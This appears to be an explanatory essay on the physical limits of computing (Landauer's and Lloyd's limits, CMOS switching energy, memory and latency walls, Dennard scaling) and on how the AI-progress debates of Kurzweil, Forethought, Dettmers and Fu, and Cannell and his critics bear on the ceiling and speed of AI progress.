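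The paper also contains two numerical errors. It gives the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4×10^-21 joules, but that is kT, and the limit is kT ln 2. This doesn't affect the result, because the range for Q_S comes from earlier theoretical estimates of the least energy an irreversible switch can use. The paper also gives 1.3×10^18 FLOP per joule for the wires alone, but the most favourable values in the table give 1.3×10^19.

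More recent work supports the range for switching energy. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 4×10^-19 joules per switch. They calculate that today's best transistors use 3 to 5×10^-17 joules, about a hundred times as much.

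The larger weakness is that the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the energy for fetching numbers from memory. A chip that must also fetch data will fall short of 4.7×10^15. The estimate also excludes reversible and analogue circuits, optical connections and carbon nanotubes, so the limit it gives applies only to one family of technology, not to computing in general.

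### The size of each gap

To compare a chip with the Landauer limit, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit multiplication turns 16 input bits into 8 output bits, so it loses at least about 8 bits, which we round to ten. Ten erasures at 300 K dissipate at least 2.9×10^-20 joules, which allows at most 3.5×10^19 FP8 operations per joule. For the table, we assume 20 erasures for FP16 and five for FP4, and apply the square rule to the CMOS estimate.

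| Chip and format | FLOP per joule | Gap to CMOS estimate | Gap to Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4×10^12 | 210-fold | 12 million-fold |
| Rubin, FP16 | 1.7×10^12 | 170-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Rubin, FP8 | 7.6×10^12 | 150-fold | 4.6 million-fold |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.5×10^13 | 310-fold | 4.6 million-fold |
| Ironwood, FP8 | 4.3×10^12 | 280-fold | 8 million-fold |
| TPU 8t, FP8 (upper estimate) | 8.5×10^12 | 140-fold | 4 million-fold |

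The gap between current chips and the Landauer limit has two main causes. First, if a transistor switch typically uses 4×10^-17 joules, it uses about 14,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Second, an FP8 operation on Rubin uses 1.3×10^-13 joules, as much as about 3,300 such switches, though much of that energy goes into wires and memory. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an erasure. A conventional 8-bit multiplier contains a few hundred gates, and if each erases about one bit, the gap shrinks from millions to roughly 10^5.

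Lloyd's limit is 5.4×10^50 operations per second for one kilogram. NVIDIA does not publish Rubin's mass, but if the chip and its board weigh about a kilogram, its 17.5×10^15 FP8 operations per second is below the limit by a factor of 3×10^34. Counting each FLOP as a thousand elementary operations would reduce this to 3×10^31. Against Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 operations per second for ordinary matter, the factor is between 10^20 and 10^24. We can learn little from these ratios about how much chips can improve, even if we set aside Jordan's objection to the limit. By Lloyd's formula, a machine holding only 3×10^-18 joules could match Rubin's FP8 rate. Rubin turns 2,300 joules into heat every second, and the need to remove that heat constrains its designers.

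### The cost of moving data

Much of that heat comes from moving numbers. Ho and colleagues put the energy for reading one bit from DRAM at about 5 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules) and the energy for an FP16 operation at about 0.15 picojoules. Reading one 16-bit number therefore costs

16 × 5 = 80 picojoules,

more than 500 times as much as the operation itself.

The energy needed to access memory varies with the type of memory. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist John Hennessy lists figures from 2016 of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for an access to DRAM outside the chip, compared with 10 for the nearest cache and 1.1 for a 16-bit multiplication. AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor, which Hennessy says uses a quarter as much power per access as ordinary memory modules. Mamaluy and colleagues still give a figure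 of up to hundreds of picojoules for each number moved.

Chips avoid most of this energy use by using each number they fetch many times. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes, so larger matrices allow more operations per number. Rubin can read up to 22 terabytes per second from its memory. At that rate, it must perform about 360 FP16 operations for every 16-bit number it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. This constraint, which engineers call the memory wall, arose because arithmetic has become faster and cheaper much more quickly than memory has. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading at full speed would take about 880 watts, more than a third of Rubin's power.

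Training a language model uses large matrices, which let a chip reuse data from memory many times. Generating text for one user allows little reuse, because the model produces one word fragment at a time and the chip has to read the parameters again for each. A chip that serves many users at once can use each read for all of them. Google has built a separate chip for generating text, the TPU 8i, with three times as much on-chip memory as the previous generation.

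Making only arithmetic more efficient would worsen the imbalance between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to read data. A chip at the CMOS estimate would use 2×10^-16 joules per FP4 operation, but reading a 4-bit number at today's efficiency would take 20 picojoules, as much as about 90,000 operations.

### Why progress slowed

For decades, smaller transistors ran faster without producing more heat per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage V, by a factor s, its capacitance C falls by s and V² falls by s², so the energy per switch, CV², falls by s³. The same area now holds s² times as many transistors, and each can switch s times as fast. That makes s³ times as many switches per second, each using 1/s³ of the energy, so the power per unit area stays the same.

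Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages stopped falling. At room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts at the gate to cut a transistor's current tenfold, so lowering the supply voltage leaves less room between "on" and "off", and more current leaks through when the transistor is off. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power when transistors measured a micrometre to about 10% at 100 nanometres. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors with the gate on three sides of a raised channel. FinFETs reduced leakage by orders of magnitude. By their figures, 80 billion older transistors would leak about 520 watts, and the same number of FinFETs about 0.01 watts. Supply voltages nevertheless remain around 0.7 volts.

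At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of s cuts the energy per switch only by s, while the number of transistors per unit area grows by s². Power per unit area therefore rises by s even if the clock gets no faster. Beyond a certain point, a chip cannot run all its transistors at once without overheating, and designers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon". According to ServeTheHome's account of the eighth-generation TPUs, dark silicon is one reason Google builds separate chips for training and serving models.

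Chip makers responded with specialised designs and more power. In a general-purpose processor, controlling one instruction uses 20 to 40 picojoules, according to Hennessy, far more than the multiplication it may perform. AI chips spread that energy over thousands of operations. Hennessy thinks designers have already made most of the easy gains from specialisation. Chip makers have also raised the power per chip, which increases speed but not efficiency. It has risen tenfold, from 225 watts for a 2012 NVIDIA chip to 2,300 watts for Rubin, according to MUFG.

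Computations per joule have doubled at regular intervals, a pattern known as Koomey's law, but the doubling time has slowed from about 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 to about 2.7 years since. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and in late 2026 Epoch AI still estimated the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

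Rubin fits that trend only if switching to shorter number formats counts as progress. In FP16 it is 1.2 times as efficient as the H100, whereas four years of 40% annual improvement would have made it almost four times as efficient. Most of the improvement has come from moving from FP16 to FP8 and FP4, and designers can halve 4 bits only twice before they reach a single bit.

If efficiency kept growing by 40% a year from Rubin's level, chips would reach the CMOS estimate in about 2041 for FP8 and 2043 for FP4. The model's uncertainty moves these dates by about five years either way. Chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 2072, but only with a technology other than conventional CMOS. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years instead, the FP8 dates would be 2046 for the CMOS estimate and 2086 for the Landauer limit. Lloyd's limit can't be dated this way because it does not depend on how much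 energy a chip dissipates.

### Signal delay

Distance also limits computers, however little energy they use. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and in one tick light travels 16 centimetres through a vacuum. Signals in wires are slower. Light takes a third of a microsecond, or about 600 ticks, to cross a 100-metre data centre.

This matters for training because part of the work has to happen in sequence. A model processes a batch of text, adjusts its parameters, and only then starts on the next batch. Within each step, the data must pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can become before these delays stop it from finishing in three months.

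Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the calculation. By a common rule, a model with N parameters should train on 20N tokens (word fragments), so with B tokens per batch it needs 20N/B steps. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications forwards and two backwards, and each of these takes at least a time t, however many chips share the work. With n layers, the whole run lasts at least

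(20N/B) × 4nt.

A three-month run can train a model with at most 400 trillion parameters, assuming a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. This takes about 2×10^31 FLOP, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Adding chips does not raise this limit, because the time is spent waiting out the delays.

Efficiency drops much earlier, because spreading a training run over more chips gives each one smaller matrices, and moving data then takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the drop begins at about 10^28 FLOP, or 2×10^28 in Epoch AI's article, which is roughly 100 times the size of the largest runs of 2024. The threshold was lower for the H100 than for its predecessor, the A100, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its connections.

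Both thresholds depend heavily on batch size, since larger batches mean fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest useful batch grows faster with the amount of training data than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Epoch AI put that growth rate in the model and found that efficiency begins to fall at about 3×10^30 FLOP instead of 2×10^28.

The speed of light accounts for little of the 9-microsecond delay, since light could travel 2.7 kilometres in that time. About half of the delay is the minimum time for a matrix multiplication on an A100 with standard software, and the rest is network latency. The largest possible training run grows with the inverse square of the total delay, so cutting the total to 0.9 microseconds would allow a hundred times as much computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that connections like today's could go much lower than that, because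 reading from DRAM alone takes a sizeable fraction of 0.9 microseconds.

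## What the limits imply for the ceiling and speed of AI progress

Some writers take the huge gaps between current chips and the physical limits as a sign that computing, and AI with it, can keep growing for decades. Others argue that nearer, practical limits will soon stop AI progress, or will keep AI from quickly surpassing the human brain.

### Kurzweil's exponential growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for long growth in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that the computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for a century, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology reached its limits and another replaced it, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. The trend doesn't have to end until physics allows nothing better, which by Lloyd's figures is very far off,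 so Kurzweil expected the growth to last through this century.

Kurzweil lowered Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of matter to 10^42 operations per second, for a machine that would not have to run as hot as a nuclear explosion. He estimated from his growth curve that 1,000 dollars would buy that much computing by 2080. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he cut his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 operations per second but kept 2045 as his date for the singularity, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence.

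A distant physical limit doesn't mean that growth will continue until it is reached. Airliners fly about a million times slower than light, yet they are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Dennard scaling ended around the time Kurzweil's book came out, when chips were still many orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit. Lloyd himself said it was highly unlikely that Moore's law could be extrapolated as far as his laptop. The gap in 2000 was about 40 orders of magnitude, which would take some 270 years to close at one doubling every two years.

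Heat would also stop a computer long before it reached Lloyd's limit. At 10^42 operations per second, a one-kilogram machine would give off 300 billion watts even if it erased only one bit per 10^10 operations. Even if a Rubin chip cost only 1,000 dollars, performance would have to double about every eight months to reach that speed by 2080, but the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles about every two years.

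Kurzweil can reply that his evidence is the trend, which has continued through several changes of technology, and that the limits only show it has room to continue. The trend has since fallen behind his forecasts. In 2001 he predicted that a 1,000-dollar computer would perform 2×10^16 operations per second in 2023. The H100, the leading AI chip that year, performed about a twentieth as many in FP16 and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

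Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks the method could also err in the other direction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalls asking Kurzweil, at a talk around 2004, why Moore's law should keep its old pace once machines as intelligent as humans were designing the chips. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objects that human thought produced the trend, so nobody should expect it to keep the same pace after something much faster takes over the work.

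### Forethought's estimate of the room for growth

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) instead uses limits on dissipated energy. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough note. The note measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and estimates how far each source of growth could go.

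Epoch AI estimates that CMOS chips could become 200 times more energy-efficient, which Forethought treats as two orders of magnitude. To reach the Landauer limit, chips would have to improve from about 10^13 to 3×10^19 operations per joule, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to six.

The software estimate starts from a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that the jump in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would repeat, so GPT-6 would need 10^29 FLOP. If GPT-6 made as good use of each computation as a brain does, it would still have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn, so training efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude. Better training data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten. The total is then nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

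Running more chips takes more energy. Forethought puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3% and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more. Solar collectors in space could increase that by a further factor of a billion.

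| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by collectors in space | 9 | 32 |

The software figure is the largest and the least well supported. It doesn't follow from any law of physics, and its uncertainty range can raise or lower every total by three orders of magnitude. It also relies on comparing the computation used by brains and AI systems, which Yudkowsky rejects because they use computation so differently. He thinks this is as uninformative as comparing their power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

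The estimate of six orders of magnitude for chips is too high for conventional logic. Rubin's gap in FP8 shrinks from 4.6 million-fold to about 2,000-fold, or little more than three orders of magnitude, once the estimate includes an erasure for every gate in a multiplier and the 80-fold increase in energy for fast, reliable switching. Reversible computing could raise the ceiling again.

Even if the totals were right, they would not determine how fast AI could reach them. Suppose that AI does the research, that the first doubling of effective compute takes a time T, and that each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

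T(1 − f^n)/(1 − f).

An improvement of 18 orders of magnitude is about 60 doublings. If T is the time the first doubling takes and f is the ratio of each doubling's time to the previous one's, then with T at one year, the 60 doublings take just under five years when f is 0.8, 60 years when f is 1, and about 3,000 years when f is 1.1. The ceiling is the same in all three cases. With f at 0.8, raising the ceiling from 18 to 32 orders of magnitude would add only four minutes. Experiments and factories take longer than that, so no such formula can hold all the way to the ceiling.

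The value of f depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. A high ceiling leaves room for a fast takeoff but gives no information about f. Forethought itself notes that progress could slow long before any physical limit because of diminishing returns or regulation. Some sources of growth also take longer than others. New software can run on existing chips, a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a larger supply of chips requires more factories and power plants.

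### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that AI will soon reach limits far closer than Landauer's. Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that run language models in low-precision number formats.

His first premise is that useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together, and that memory takes up more and more of each chip (the memory wall). His second is that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. For years, better GPUs supplied that growth. Dettmers thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or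 2027, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

He concludes from this that superintelligence is a fantasy. In his view, an AI trying to improve itself would face the same rising costs and find little left to improve, because GPUs and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are both close to physically optimal.

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level GPU programs, replied within days. *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Together AI's summary of his case, says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that chips serving finished models often use less than 10%. He adds that models lag behind hardware because those in use today were trained on older chips.

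Estimates of utilisation vary widely. Fu cites DeepSeek-V3 as a run with about 20% utilisation, but Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculates about 37% from published data. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization*, citing The Information, gives 11% for xAI's roughly 550,000 GPUs.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make training five times as fast. According to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, training a large model in FP4 is about 1.9 times as fast as in FP8. Together these would make training about 9.5 times as fast, close to the order of magnitude that Fu says is available, but no real system reaches 100% utilisation. Engineers can also make the gain from better utilisation only once, so the improvements Fu describes would only postpone the end of scaling.

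Software can still improve very quickly where it starts out poor. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that one model's output per chip on AMD hardware rose 110-fold in 26 days, though from a barely optimised start. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu argued that AI agents could already help write the specialised GPU programs that such gains depend on. If so, AI is already improving part of the system that Dettmers considered nearly finished.

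The chips released since December 2025 are evidence for Dettmers's view of arithmetic but against his view of memory. Rubin's efficiency gains came mostly from shorter number formats. However, it reads 22 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 8 for Blackwell, the previous generation, and 3.35 for the H100. Memory bandwidth per watt has doubled since the H100.

His date for the end of scaling is plausible only under pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI gives two thresholds at which training loses efficiency to data movement. The compute used in training runs has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, runs would reach the lower threshold, 2×10^28 FLOP, in about 2027 and the higher one, 3×10^30 FLOP, around 2030.

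Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in what models can do, but no plateau followed. Models released during 2026 solve problems in mathematics and programming that no model could solve when he wrote. His second year runs until December 2027, so the forecast about scaling is still open. His argument against superintelligence requires both an end to hardware gains and software that is near its limit, and he asserts the second without deriving a bound. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use, which suggests that large gains remain.

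### How close the brain is to the limit

The brain's energy efficiency has also been used to argue that AI will advance slowly. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) reasons that if the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, chips that matched it could still improve a millionfold, and AI might compress two decades of hardware progress into a much shorter time. But if the brain is already near the practical limit, AI will have used up most of the available gains by the time it matches the brain.

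Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is near that limit. In his model, a bit that rarely flips by accident needs about one electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and passing a bit across each tile takes that much energy. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or 10 with weaker signals and heavy error correction. Wires in real chips use energy in this range. For the brain's roughly one million kilometres of wiring, at about ten bits per second, the model gives about one watt.

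Synapses, the connections between neurons, add a similar amount. Cannell compares each signal crossing a synapse to an 8-bit multiplication carried out by about 100,000 charged particles, and estimates 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. He puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

Yudkowsky had estimated in 2021 that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because neurons pump thousands of ions across their membranes to send one spike. The two estimates are compatible because they compare the brain with different limits. By Cannell's figures, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, or 10^13 to 10^14 per joule. At ten erasures per operation, the Landauer limit allows 3.5×10^19 per joule, or 350,000 to 3.5 million times as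 many. Cannell's figures are therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's estimate, and the dispute is over whether to compare the brain with the Landauer limit or a much stricter one.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes the stricter limit. The energy that keeps a bit stable need not turn into heat when the bit is erased, because a circuit can recover it. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs at least about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover their signal energy, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently. With that restriction the claim holds, but it is a claim about engineering, and better engineering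 could overturn it.

His model of wires is questionable even for conventional chips. The physicist Steven Byrnes, whose objections appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in much less time than that, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring tiles never hold different values, so no bit passes from tile to tile and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy per nanometre.

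Another contestant calculated the energy lost in a real cable. A 100-metre rigid coaxial cable turns 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal into heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's figure of 10. Cannell replied that actual coaxial links use 1 to 5 in the same units, and that his figure was for the fine wires on chips.

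The energy needed to charge a wire explains more simply why Cannell's model closely matches real chips. By the formula that Ho and colleagues use, a millimetre of wire at today's capacitance takes about 100 femtojoules at 0.7 volts, but only 2 at 0.1 volts. The voltage that transistors need determines this energy, which can fall below Cannell's minimum.

The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he became much more sceptical and judged the tile model probably invalid. Two physicists had already reached similar conclusions about the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the theoretical limits, though he notes that cells build proteins very efficiently. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020),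 Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

### What energy per operation leaves open

Byrnes writes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that he never thought the dispute mattered directly for the risks of AI. A machine could surpass a brain in ways other than energy per operation, and Cannell's own figures show that it could do so by a wide margin.

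Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell calculates that a machine with the brain's efficiency would draw 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. He thinks this is one reason brains are slow, since an object the size of a brain giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. A data centre can spread that heat over a much larger space, and a full Ironwood system already draws 10 megawatts. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take 32 seconds, though the longer wires in a spread-out machine would slow it somewhat.

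Energy use also limits how many AIs can run at once. According to a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world's power supply of nearly five terawatts could run 250 million AIs if each drew 20 kilowatts, about a thousand times as much as a brain. Cannell expects each to draw about one kilowatt or less, which would allow billions. He thinks GPU production will limit AI before energy does.

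The energy argument does not cover the quality of algorithms, and a better learning method can raise ability on the same chips and power. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected that a takeoff would begin when somebody found algorithms as capable as the brain's, even if the hardware was less efficient. Cannell believes the brain's software is fairly efficient too, because AI researchers keep arriving at similar designs, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.
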